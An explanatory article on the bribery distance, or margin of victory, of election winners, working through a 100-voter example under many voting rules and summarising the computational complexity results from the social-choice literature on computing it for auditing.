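# How many voters would have to be bribed to change an election's winner, and what that says about the result

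## Elections, voting rules and the fewest voters to bribe

The bribery distance of an election winner is the smallest number of votes that someone would have to change before that candidate stops being the sole winner. It measures how close the election was. When everybody votes for a single candidate, the distance is simple to calculate from the published totals. When voters rank the candidates, as in Australia, or award points for every place on a ballot, as in some committees, the lead that officials announce can be a poor guide to the bribery distance.

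In research papers, the margin of victory usually means the smallest number of voters who would have to be bribed to change the winner. Newspapers use the same phrase for the winner's lead, which is about twice as large in a plain count of votes. The term bribery comes from *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006), which describes an outsider paying people to vote as told. The term was not meant as a moral judgement of the voters: "Bribes are simply payments." In later work, a bribed vote is any vote that someone or something changes, with or without payment, so it includes a ballot that a scanner misreads.

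### Votes, profiles and rules

An election consists of a set of candidates and a list of votes, called the profile. In most of the research, a vote ranks all the candidates from most to least preferred, with no ties. A voting rule takes any profile and returns a winner, or several winners if candidates tie. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) uses these definitions but, to fit real ballots, also allows a voter to rank only some of the candidates. Any candidate left off counts as lower than every candidate the voter ranked.

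The same profile can have different winners under different rules. Take 100 voters and three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 39 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 10 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

Under plurality, each voter gives one point to their top-ranked candidate and none to the others. Candidate *a* has 51 points, *b* has 39 and *c* has 10, so *a* wins.

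The Borda count also uses the lower places. With $m$ candidates, each voter gives $m-1$ points to their first choice, $m-2$ to their second and so on down to zero, so here the three places are worth two, one and zero points. Candidate *a* gets $2 \times 51 = 102$ points, *b* gets $51 + 2 \times 39 + 10 = 139$, and *c* gets 59. Although a majority of voters put *a* first, *b* wins because the other 49 all put *a* last and nobody puts *b* last. Plurality and Borda are both positional scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points to each place in a ranking.

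In approval voting, each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, without ranking them, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The table does not determine the winner, because a ranking does not show which candidates a voter finds acceptable. If all 100 voters approve only their favourite, *a* wins with 51 approvals, but if they all approve their top two, *b* wins with 100.

Under the Bucklin rule, each candidate's score is the smallest number $t$ such that more than half of the voters rank that candidate among their top $t$, and the candidate with the lowest score wins. Candidate *a* has 51 first places out of 100, so *a* wins with $t = 1$. If several candidates share the lowest $t$, Boehmer and colleagues choose the one whom the most voters rank in their top $t$. *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) analyses a simplified version that leaves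 them tied.

Two rules count in rounds. Plurality with runoff keeps the two candidates with the most first places and lets a majority choose between them. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next preference on each ballot, until one candidate remains. With three candidates, the two rules work the same way. Under both, candidate *c* is eliminated with 10 votes, all 10 pass to *b*, and *a* wins by 51 to 49. Many papers, including Xia's, call IRV the single transferable vote, a name that more properly belongs to the multi-seat version.

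The remaining rules compare candidates in pairs. In the example, 51 voters prefer *a* to *b*, the same 51 prefer *a* to *c*, and 90 prefer *b* to *c*.

- Copeland gives a candidate one point for every such contest won and, depending on the version, anything from nothing to a full point for a draw. The highest total wins.
- Maximin judges each candidate by his or her worst contest. Candidate *a*'s worst result is a lead of two votes, *b*'s is a deficit of two and *c*'s is a deficit of 80, so *a* wins.
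- Ranked pairs takes the contests in order, largest majority first, and writes each result into a final ranking unless it contradicts what is already there. Here *b* goes above *c*, then *a* goes above both, and the top of the ranking wins.

A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head always wins under Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs. Such a candidate can lose under the Borda count, so *b* can win under that rule on the same 100 ballots.

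### Counting changed votes

Suppose a profile $P$ of $n$ votes has a single winner $w$ under some rule. The bribery distance is the smallest number $k$ of votes that can be changed so that $w$ is no longer the only winner. A changed vote may become any vote the rule allows, and the number of votes stays at $n$. Rewriting a whole ballot counts as one change, and so does swapping two adjacent names on it.

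Under plurality, the bribery distance is half the score gap (the winner's score minus the runner-up's), rounded up. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up shrinks the gap by two, and no single changed vote can shrink it by more. In the example, the gap is $51 - 39 = 12$, so the distance is 6. If six of *a*'s voters switch to *b*, the totals become 45, 45 and 10.

That is a tie, which is enough because *a* is no longer the sole winner. If *a* had to lose outright, the answer would be 7. Papers differ on whether a tie counts, so anyone comparing their numbers has to check which convention each paper uses. Xia defines the margin of victory as the smallest number of votes that must be changed to change the set of winners. When the original profile has one winner, this is the same as the number needed to end that candidate's sole victory. For IRV and ranked pairs, however, Xia breaks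 ties using a fixed order of the candidates and of the pairs of candidates, respectively. Those rules therefore always produce a single winner, and a challenger who draws level may or may not benefit. For plurality, the choice of convention changes the answer by at most one vote, and only when the gap is even.

*Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, a set of talk slides by Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011), gives an example in which B wins the same 29 ballots under two voting rules, but the number of voters who must be bribed to change the winner differs. Fifteen voters rank B, A, C; ten rank A, B, C; and four rank C, A, B. Under plurality, B leads A by five votes. Each voter who switches from B to A cuts that lead by two, so three must be bribed. Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), C is eliminated and A picks up C's four votes, so B wins by only 15 to 14, and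 bribing one voter to move from B to A reverses the result.

### Unseating a winner or electing a favourite

Destructive bribery means changing votes so that the current winner loses or ties, no matter who benefits. The bribery distance is the smallest number of voters whose votes must change to do this. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) states that computing the margin of victory is the same as finding the optimal destructive bribery against the current winner. Constructive bribery aims to make a particular candidate win. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) states this problem as whether someone can make a given candidate a winner by modifying the preference lists of at most $k$ voters.

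Because a destructive briber can take the cheapest route to any rival, the destructive number is never larger than the number for electing a particular rival outright. It can be much smaller. Suppose someone wants *c*, with 10 first places, to win the 100-voter election under plurality. After $k$ bribes *c* holds $10 + k$ votes and the other two share $90 - k$. For neither of them to be ahead of *c*, their combined total can be at most twice *c*'s:

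$$90 - k \le 2(10 + k), \quad \text{so} \quad k \ge 23\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Making *c* win takes 24 changed votes, four times as many as unseating *a*. Faliszewski and colleagues gave a procedure for finding them. It moves one voter at a time from any candidate who is currently winning to the favourite, here *c*, until the favourite wins. The first 12 bribed voters all come from *a*, which brings *a* down to *b*'s 39. The next 12 come from *a* and *b*, six each, and the final count is 34 for *c* and 33 for each of the others. The convention on ties makes no difference here, because *c* is still behind after 23 bribes.

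The number of voters to bribe also depends on how the briber may change their votes. Faliszewski and colleagues also studied negative bribery, in which attackers never bribe anyone to vote for their preferred candidate, because a sudden flood of votes for that candidate might attract attention. Under this restriction, an attacker working for *b* has to move 12 of *a*'s voters to *c*, whereas six would be enough if they could go straight to *b*. An attacker working for *c* cannot succeed, because no candidate ranks below *c* to take the surplus votes.

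### From attack to yardstick

Research on bribery in elections grew out of work from the 1970s by Gibbard and by Satterthwaite, later extended by Duggan and Schwartz, which showed that essentially every voting system sometimes rewards voters who misreport their preferences. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked whether working out how to manipulate an election could at least take too long to be practical. They and others studied voters who lie about their preferences, and organisers who add or remove candidates or voters. Faliszewski and colleagues noticed that nobody seemed to have asked the same question about paying voters, and they studied it for a range of voting rules, with and without individual prices and unequal voting weights. This research treats computational difficulty as a protection against such attacks.

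Xia studied the same quantity, the margin of victory, for its use in election administration. Voting machines can record votes wrongly because of software bugs, programming mistakes or devices that tamper with their memory, and Xia cites a survey in which at least thirty US states had reported such problems by 2007. Officials who check paper records against the electronic count need to know how many wrong records could change the winner, so they want this number to be easy to compute. A table by Rivest and colleagues lists the "desired complexity" as "high" for bribery and "low" for the margin of victory. Xia concluded that results showing the computation is easy are useful for auditing elections, even though they disappoint people who hoped its difficulty would protect elections.

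An official also has the complete electronic record of the votes, while a briber usually has only partial information about how people will vote. The bribery problem assumes that every vote is known, so it fits the official's situation better.

The smallest number of voters who would have to be bribed to change the winner also measures how robust the result is to mistaken votes. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) introduces the number this way, counting an outcome as robust if it is large. The mistakes can be errors of judgment as well as mechanical ones. *On the Robustness of Winners* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) describes a university department that chooses a new professor by Borda count. Some members then wonder whether colleagues ranked two similar candidates on impulse. The 2022 paper by Boehmer and colleagues adds people who vote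 in a hurry or without enough information.

This broader reading has a drawback, because a briber picks the most useful voters and tells them how to vote, whereas errors can affect any ballot and change it in any direction. Six misread ballots would tie the plurality count in the 100-voter election only if all six turned a vote for *a* into a vote for *b*. An error in the other direction would increase *a*'s lead. The bribery distance is therefore a worst case, as Boehmer and colleagues object in the 2022 paper, and by itself it doesn't give the probability that the result is wrong.

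The definition doesn't cover lost ballots, because finding them changes the number of votes. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) treats the fewest ballots that must be added to change the winner as a separate question. Under plurality, a new ballot for *b* closes the gap by one vote, while switching a ballot from *a* to *b* closes it by two, so *b* would need 12 new ballots to tie with *a*.

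### What makes the number hard to compute

An obvious way to find a bribery distance is to try every possible set of bribes. There are about 1.19 billion ways to choose six voters out of 100, not counting the different ways those six could then vote. With 1,000 voters and a distance of 60, the number of ways to choose the voters has 98 digits. Computer scientists therefore ask whether a method exists that avoids this search. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Halving the plurality gap easily runs in polynomial time, and so does the vote-by-vote procedure for electing *c*, which never needs more bribes than there are voters.

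For other problems nobody knows such a method. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proposed list of 300 names is quick to check, but finding one seems to take something close to trying every group. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, given the right evidence. Asking whether $k$ changed votes can unseat a winner is in NP whenever the winner is quick to compute under the voting rule, because the evidence is the altered ballots, which anyone can recount.

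A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. To show that a new problem is this hard, researchers usually translate a known NP-complete problem into it. Faliszewski and colleagues did this for plurality elections in which voters have both weights and prices. They started from the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a voter whose weight and price both equal that number. All the voters support the same one of two candidates, and the briber's budget is exactly half the total. The briber can buy at most half the weight, and the other candidate needs at least half to tie. The bribery works only if some group of voters adds up to exactly half, so a fast method for the bribery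 problem would also solve the puzzle quickly.

That proof needs only two candidates, but the problem becomes easy again if either the weights or the prices are removed. The difficulty also depends on the briber's goal. Under approval voting, deciding whether a briber can make a chosen candidate win is NP-complete, but Xia found a polynomial-time method for the bribery distance, where the briber only has to unseat the current winner. According to *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014), bribery problems are NP-complete for most typical rules, and only the simplest rules have polynomial-time algorithms.

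The P versus NP question, which asks whether NP-complete problems have fast methods, was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes they have none, but expects no proof of this in his lifetime. Such a proof would cover only the worst inputs. As Fortnow notes, programs could still work perfectly well on the cases people care about, and real elections are seldom designed to be difficult.

The chance that random changes unseat an election's winner depends on how many of the possible changes do so, and counting these can be harder than deciding whether any exist. A problem is #P-hard (read "sharp-P hard") if solving it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), nobody knows whether such counts are possible in polynomial time. The 2020 paper by Boehmer and colleagues shows that, under plurality, deciding whether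 a given number of swaps of candidates ranked next to each other can make someone win takes polynomial time, but counting the ways to do it is #P-hard.

Some hard problems become manageable when one feature of the input is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature of size $k$ if its running time is at most some function of $k$ multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the whole input. For bribery, the natural feature to try is the number of candidates. Voters with identical rankings are interchangeable, so a bribery plan only has to state how many voters go from each old ranking to each new one, including those whose ranking stays the same. Three candidates allow six rankings, so 36 numbers describe any plan, whether there are 100 voters or 100 million. Ten candidates allow 3,628,800 rankings, and the approach may no longer be practical. *Multivariate Analysis of Swap Bribery*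 (2010) showed that, for a large class of voting systems, bribery is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates when the briber pays for each swap of two adjacent candidates in a voter's ranking.

Some papers go further and state a minimum running time for a problem. Many of these lower bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. The conjecture held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, but it is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within days. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support,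 although some may still be true. Proofs of NP-completeness and #P-hardness never depended on it. The refutation also did not make elections easier to analyse in practice, because OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

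## Computing the number under scoring, runoff and pairwise rules

Xia found that the bribery distance can be computed in polynomial time for scoring rules, approval voting, Bucklin and plurality with runoff. For Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs, the problem is NP-complete. The table lists these results with the distances in the 100-voter election, where 51 voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, 39 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and 10 rank them *c*, *b*, *a*.

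| Rule | Winner | Voters to bribe | Finding the number in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | *a* | 6 | Polynomial time |
| Borda | *b* | 10 | Polynomial time |
| Approval, if everyone approves their top two | *b* | 25 | Polynomial time |
| Bucklin | *a* | 1 | Polynomial time |
| Plurality with runoff | *a* | 1 | Polynomial time |
| Copeland | *a* | 1 | NP-complete |
| Maximin | *a* | 1 | NP-complete |
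| Ranked pairs | *a* | 1 or 2, depending on the tie-break | NP-complete even to tell whether one bribe is enough |

Candidate *a* leads *b* by 12 first places, so changing the winner under plurality takes six bribes. But *a* has only a bare majority of first places and beats each rival head to head by 51 to 49, and the last five rules in the table depend on those majorities.

### Scoring rules

To unseat a winner $w$ under a scoring rule, a briber only has to raise one rival to a tie with $w$ on points. For each rival $r$, the algorithm calculates how many more points each ballot gives to $w$ than to $r$ and sorts the ballots by that difference, largest first. It then replaces ballots one at a time in that order with a ranking that puts $r$ first and $w$ last, until $r$ has at least as many points as $w$. The bribery distance is the smallest number of replacements needed across all rivals.

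This greedy choice is optimal because the gap between $w$ and $r$ is a plain sum over ballots. Suppose first place is worth $s_1$ points and last place $s_m$, and a ballot gives $w$ an advantage of $\delta$ points over $r$. The most hostile ballot possible gives $r$ an advantage of $s_1 - s_m$. Replacing the old ballot with it closes the gap by

$$\delta + (s_1 - s_m).$$

The second term is the same for every ballot, so the best ballots to replace are those with the largest $\delta$. The amount each replacement closes the gap doesn't depend on which other ballots are replaced, so replacing the top $k$ ballots closes the gap at least as much as replacing any other $k$. The order of the candidates between $r$ and $w$ makes no difference, because $w$ still loses if a third candidate overtakes both.

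In the 100-voter election, *b* wins under Borda with 139 points to *a*'s 102, a gap of 37. Changing a *b*, *c*, *a* ballot to *a*, *c*, *b* closes the gap by four, because *b* loses two points and *a* gains two. Changing a *c*, *b*, *a* ballot would close it by only three and an *a*, *b*, *c* ballot by one, so the briber buys *b*, *c*, *a* voters, of whom there are 39. After nine bribes *b* still leads by 121 to 120, and the tenth puts *a* ahead by 122 to 119. The other rival, *c*, is 80 points behind *b*, and no ballot can close that gap by more than three, so making *c* win would take 27 bribes. The distance is therefore the 10 bribes needed to elect *a*.

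The argument fails if the briber wants a particular candidate to win, because the middle of the ballot then matters. Somebody has to come second on every bribed ballot, and giving points to the wrong candidate can make that candidate win. Rivest and colleagues list a closely related problem under Borda, in which a group of new voters tries to elect a favourite. This problem can be solved in polynomial time for one new voter but is NP-complete for two or more.

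Electing a favourite becomes much harder to compute than unseating the winner when voters have unequal weights, as shareholders do. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, with three candidates and a limit on the number of bribes, deciding whether bribery can elect a favourite under weighted Borda is NP-complete. Unseating the winner is still easy to compute, because the algorithm only has to multiply the amount each bribed ballot would take off the winner's lead by the voter's weight before sorting.

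### Approval voting

The same method works for approval voting, with each bribed ballot replaced by one that approves only the rival. The replacement closes the gap by two if the old ballot approved the winner but not the rival, and by one if it approved both or neither. Suppose all 100 voters approve their top two candidates, so that *b* has 100 approvals, *a* has 51 and *c* has 49. To elect *a*, a briber would target the 49 voters who approve *b* and *c*. After 24 bribes *b* leads *a* by 76 to 75, and the 25th puts *a* ahead. Electing *c* would take 26 bribes.

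Deciding whether a given number of bribes can elect a chosen candidate $p$ is NP-complete, because $p$ has to catch up with every candidate ahead at the same time. Faliszewski and colleagues proved this using exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of choosing triples from a list so that each item in a collection appears in exactly one chosen triple.

Suppose there are six items and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. Each item becomes a candidate, and for each triple, one voter approves exactly its three candidates. Further voters, who approve one candidate each, bring every item up to four approvals and give $p$ one. The briber can buy two ballots, which raises $p$ to at most three approvals, so all six items must lose at least one. Two ballots with three approvals each can do this only if they have no candidate in common. Here the briber buys {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and all seven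 candidates tie on three approvals. With hundreds of items and triples, nobody knows a fast way to find such a selection, or to tell whether one exists. A briber who only wants to unseat a winner doesn't face this problem, because only one rival has to beat the winner.

### Bucklin and plurality with runoff

In the 100-voter election, one bribe stops *a* from being the sole winner under each of four rules. The briber pays one of *a*'s 51 supporters to rank the candidates *b*, *c*, *a* instead. Then 50 voters rank *a* first and the other 50 rank *a* last, while 90 voters still prefer *b* to *c*.

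| Rule | Before the bribe | After the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Bucklin (lowest score wins) | *a* 1, *b* 2, *c* 3 | *b* 2, *a* 3, *c* 3 |
| Plurality with runoff | *a* beats *b* by 51 to 49 | *a* and *b* tie on 50 |
| Copeland, half a point for a draw | *a* 2, *b* 1, *c* 0 | *b* 1½, *a* 1, *c* ½ |
| Maximin | *a* 2, *b* −2, *c* −80 | *a* 0, *b* 0, *c* −80 |

Under Bucklin and this version of Copeland, *b* wins outright. Under maximin and plurality with runoff, *a* and *b* tie, and a second bribe would give *b* a clear win. If Copeland gives a full point for a draw, *a* and *b* tie on two points each.

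Xia's algorithm for Bucklin tries every rival $r$ and every level $l$. To succeed at level $l$, the briber needs more than half of the voters to rank $r$ among their top $l$, and no more than half to rank $w$ among their top $l-1$. Ranking $r$ first and $w$ last is again the best replacement. Depending on the old ballot, this adds a voter to $r$'s count, removes one from $w$'s, does both or does neither. The algorithm counts the ballots of each kind and starts by replacing those where the change does both. It can stop at the first level above half the number of candidates, because each voter's top $l$ then includes more than half of the candidates, so at least one candidate must have a majority.

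In the example, all 100 voters already rank *b* among their top two, so *b* needs no extra support at level 2. At level 1, 51 voters rank *a* first, which is one too many for *b* to win.

Under plurality with runoff, a briber can unseat $w$ in two ways. One is to keep $w$ out of the runoff by giving two rivals at least as many first places as $w$. The algorithm takes $k$ first places from $w$ and checks whether those $k$ votes are enough to bring the two strongest rivals up to $w$'s remaining total. Keeping *a* out of the runoff takes 21 bribes. After 20, *a* still leads *c* by 31 to 30, and after 21, the count is 39 for *b*, 31 for *c* and 30 for *a*.

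The other way is to let $w$ reach the runoff and lose it to a rival. For each rival $r$, the algorithm tries every possible number $l$ of first places for $r$. No other candidate except $w$ may have more than $l$, so the algorithm bribes away any surplus. Where it can, it bribes voters who prefer $w$ to $r$, because each of those bribes also changes the runoff margin by two votes, while bribing someone who already prefers $r$ doesn't change it. Any bribes left over go to $w$'s supporters. The algorithm then checks whether $r$ at least ties with $w$ head to head. It has to try every rival because the smallest set of bribes may bring in a candidate who missed the original runoff.

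### Copeland and maximin

Under Copeland and maximin, the briber's difficulty is deciding whose ballots to buy. Each bought ballot ranks the rival first and the winner last, and the order of the other candidates doesn't affect the comparison between those two.

Xia's proof for maximin also translates the exact-cover puzzle into an election. With 18 items and a list of triples, a solution consists of six triples. The election has one candidate for each item, a current winner $w$ and a challenger $r$. Head to head, $w$ leads $r$ by 11 votes and each item by 15, and each item leads $r$ by 11. Such leads are easy to arrange by adding pairs of ballots that rank two candidates in the same order and every other two in opposite orders. The briber can bribe six voters.

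One bribe changes a head-to-head lead by at most two votes. Six bribes can therefore turn $w$'s lead over $r$ into a deficit of one, giving $w$ a maximin score of −1, but $w$ will still lead every item by at least three. Only $r$ can then match $w$'s score, and to do so it must trail no item by more than one vote. Each item's lead over $r$ has to fall from 11 to 1, so at least five of the six bribed voters must have originally ranked that item above $r$.

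Each triple in the puzzle has one voter, who ranks $w$ first, then the 15 items outside the triple, then $r$, then the three items in the triple. Buying that ballot helps $r$ against the 15 items but misses the other three. Six bribes produce 18 misses, and no item can be missed twice, so the six triples must contain each of the 18 items exactly once. The voters added to arrange the leads are no use to the briber, because each of their ballots would miss more than three items.

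*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* had already proved destructive bribery NP-complete for Copeland, also by reduction from exact cover. In the proof, the current winner beats every other candidate head to head, and $k$ bribes can reverse only the contest with the challenger. A tie for first place does not count as success, so even after the winner loses that contest, only a candidate who beats everyone can overtake the winner. The challenger must therefore also beat all $3k$ items, each of which leads the challenger by one vote. Each ballot worth buying moves the challenger past the three items in one triple. The number of voters is odd, so no contest is drawn, and the proof holds however Copeland scores draws.

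In these proofs, the problem is hard because one bought ballot affects many comparisons at once. Some of this difficulty disappears when the briber pays for smaller changes. Faliszewski and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for electing a favourite under approval voting when each bribe adds or removes a single approval. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* gives a simple greedy method for unseating a Copeland winner when voters state a separate preference for every pair of candidates and the briber pays for each preference changed. In *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery* (2018), the briber pays to move the winner down voters' rankings, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time under maximin. Moving only the winner doesn't change any contest between the other candidates, so the briber never has to choose between triples.

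### Ranked pairs

Under ranked pairs, it is hard to decide how to fill in even one bribed ballot. A small change in one candidate's lead over another can alter the order in which the rule considers the pairwise contests. That can change which later results contradict the ranking built so far. The position of every candidate on the ballot may therefore matter, and there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to rank 20 candidates.

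Xia started from a known NP-complete problem, deciding whether one extra voter can make a chosen candidate win under ranked pairs. The proof adds two candidates to that election and about twice as many voters as it already had. One of the new candidates wins, and a single bribe can replace that winner only with the chosen candidate. The bribe works only if the bribed voter's ballot ranks the original candidates in an order that would also let the extra voter make the chosen candidate win. A fast test for whether one bribe can change the winner would therefore solve an NP-complete problem. The proof relies on a particular order for breaking ties. A similar argument shows that the test is also hard under IRV, however ties are broken.

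In the 100-voter election, one bribe ties both of *a*'s contests at 50 to 50, so the tie-break decides whether *a* still wins. Two bribes make *a* lose both contests, and *b* wins.

### How close an approximation can get

An official may not need the exact distance. A factor-2 approximation algorithm finds a set of bribes that changes the winner and is at most twice as large as necessary, so the distance is at least half the size of that set.

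Xia gives such an algorithm for maximin. One changed ballot moves any candidate's maximin score by at most two, so it narrows the difference between two candidates' scores by at most four. If the winner has score $S(w)$ and the best other candidate has $S(r)$, the distance is at least

$$\frac{S(w) - S(r)}{4}.$$

The algorithm finds bribes that work by choosing voters who prefer the winner $w$ in $w$'s worst contest and giving each of them a ballot with $r$ first and $w$ last. Every such ballot lowers $w$'s score by two and cannot lower $r$'s, so $(S(w) - S(r))/2$ of them are enough, which is exactly twice the lower bound. In the 100-voter election, *a* scores 2 and *b* scores −2, so the lower bound is 1. This is the true distance, but the algorithm changes two ballots.

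The smallest number of new ballots that would unseat the winner also bounds the maximin distance, and it takes polynomial time to find. Xia shows that the distance is never larger than this number. The distance is also at least half of it, because under any rule that depends only on head-to-head leads, a new ballot with the reverse ranking cancels an old one. Anyone who can unseat the winner by changing $k$ ballots can therefore do so by adding $2k$, the reverse of each old ballot and a copy of each replacement. In the example, the smallest number of new ballots is two, so the distance is 1 or 2.

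For Copeland, the guarantee is weaker and depends on the number of candidates $m$. The algorithm first finds a lower bound on the distance by assuming that $t$ bribes shift all of the winner's contests by $2t$ votes against the winner, and all of a rival's contests by $2t$ votes in the rival's favour. Real bribes can't do more than that, so the smallest $t$ at which some rival catches up is a lower bound.

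The algorithm must then find real ballots that produce the same shift. If the winner beats ten candidates, at least half the voters prefer the winner to each of them, so at least one voter prefers the winner to five or more of the ten. Changing that voter's ballot can reduce the winner's margin in at least half of the contests, and changing a second ballot can do the same in at least half of the remaining ones. About $\log_2 m$ ballots cover all the contests once. The algorithm does the same for the rival's contests and repeats the process $t$ times. The result is at most $2(\log_2 m + 1)$ times the true distance, which is a factor of 8 for eight candidates.

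Xia considers this a good ratio in practice, because most political elections have few candidates. The factor is still large for an official, who can't use it to distinguish an election that 100 changed votes would overturn from one that would take 800. The lower bound $t$ is more useful, because fewer than $t$ errors could not have changed the winner.

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ranked pairs can guarantee an estimate of the number of bribes within a factor below 2. Such an algorithm would have to return 1 when one bribe is enough, since its answer must be a whole number below 2, and a larger number when more are needed. It would therefore solve the single-bribe problem, which is NP-hard. The same reasoning applies to IRV.

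### Schulze and cup elections

Later work extended these results to two more rules, one of which is the Schulze rule. It also starts from the head-to-head leads, but it uses chains of contests as well as direct ones. A chain from one candidate to another is as strong as the smallest lead along it. A candidate wins if, for every rival, the strongest chain to that rival is at least as strong as the strongest chain back. The Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation have used this rule. In the 100-voter election it elects *a*, and one bribe makes *a* and *b* tie.

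Parkes and Xia (2012), in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, proved that bribery is NP-hard under Schulze, both for electing a favourite and for unseating the winner. Unseating becomes easy when the number of bribes is fixed. A computer can try removing each set of that many voters and use a polynomial-time algorithm to check whether the same number of new ballots can stop the current winner from winning alone. Under ranked pairs, the problem is hard even for one bribe.

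Schulze allows a feasible test for whether one or two wrong ballots could have changed the winner, while under ranked pairs no polynomial-time test exists unless P equals NP. Parkes and Xia counted this difference in favour of ranked pairs and recommended the rule for practical use, as it also resists other kinds of manipulation. An auditor would prefer Schulze because the test is feasible.

In cup elections, candidates meet in a knockout tournament with a fixed draw, and a majority of the voters decides each match. Reisch, Rothe and Schend (2014), in *The Margin of Victory in Schulze, Cup, and Copeland Elections*, proved that deciding whether bribing $k$ voters can change the winner is NP-complete. They started from the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether $k$ points in a network can touch every link. Each link becomes a candidate who leads a first-round opponent by one vote,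 and each point becomes a voter. Bribing a voter reverses the first-round matches of all the links that touch that voter's point. The original winner loses only if every link candidate loses in the first round, so the $k$ bribed voters must correspond to points that together touch every link.

Reisch and colleagues also studied how hard it is to decide whether the distance is exactly $k$. A "yes" requires showing that $k$ bribes are enough and that $k-1$ are not. A set of altered ballots proves that $k$ are enough, but an official who has found one must still show that every smaller set fails, and no short proof of that is known. For Schulze, cup and Copeland elections, the exact question is complete for DP, the class of problems in which the answer to one NP question must be yes and the answer to another must be no.

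Their paper also shows that the difficulty can depend on how the problem is defined. They constructed an artificial rule that always declares one fixed candidate a winner, along with the cup winner among the rest. With at least two candidates, this rule never has a sole winner to unseat, so destructive bribery is trivial, but finding the smallest number of ballots that changes the set of winners is NP-complete. The two problems are the same for rules that always produce one winner, but under rules that allow ties, a hardness result for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

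### Few bribes or few candidates

These results don't show that the distance is hard to find in an ordinary election, because the proofs need elections with as many candidates as the puzzle has items. Parkes and Xia call NP-hardness "merely a worst-case concept", though they add that such a barrier is better than none.

For any fixed number of bribes $k$, the problem takes polynomial time under Copeland and maximin. Xia's method tries every set of $k$ voters and gives each of them a ballot with the rival first and the winner last. With 1,000 voters and three bribes there are about 166 million sets, which a computer can check. But the running time grows roughly as the number of voters to the power $k$, so the method suits elections already known to be extremely close.

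Limiting the number of candidates also helps. Voters with the same ranking are interchangeable, so Faliszewski and colleagues could search every plan for electing a favourite in polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates. But the running time grows with roughly the 12th power of the number of voters for three candidates and the 48th power for four, which they found disappointing.

Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012), in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, showed that the power in the running time need not grow with the number of candidates. They couldn't find a way to write either rule directly as a set of linear conditions on the bribes, so their algorithm goes through every possible pattern of reasons for a result and checks separately whether $k$ bribes can produce each one. For Schulze, a pattern specifies which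 chains are strong and which link is the weak one in each competing chain. The number of patterns depends on the number of candidates, not the number of voters.

This makes bribery under both rules fixed-parameter tractable, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues conclude that the rules' resistance to attack is "quite fragile". But they also say their algorithm is too slow for practical use. Each calculation has 576 unknown whole numbers for four candidates and 14,400 for five, and there are very many patterns to check.

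Simple bounds may be more useful to an election official than any of these exact methods. Suppose the winner beats every rival head to head, the closest of them by $\Delta$ votes. Each changed ballot reduces that lead by at most two, so after fewer than $\Delta/2$ changes the winner still beats everyone. The distance is therefore at least $\Delta/2$ under Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze, and finding $\Delta$ requires only the head-to-head vote counts. Having such a winner doesn't make the exact distance easy to find, because the winners in both exact-cover proofs also beat all their rivals.

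*Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) gives an upper bound for a stricter rule, which names a winner only if one candidate beats all the others. Reversing the closest contest takes at most $\lfloor \Delta/2 \rfloor + 1$ changed ballots, so under that rule the upper and lower bounds differ by at most one. Under Copeland or maximin, a candidate who loses one contest may still win the election, so the true distance can be larger.

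Some elections have no candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 16 real ones, 14 from Scotland and two from the United States. Maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze all chose the same winner in each, apart from ties. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* shows that in such an election with $m$ candidates, if a given candidate's worst defeat is by $D$ votes, changing at most $1 + 3\log_2 m + 3D$ ballots is enough to make that candidate beat all the others. With eight candidates and a worst defeat by 10 votes, the bound is 40 ballots.

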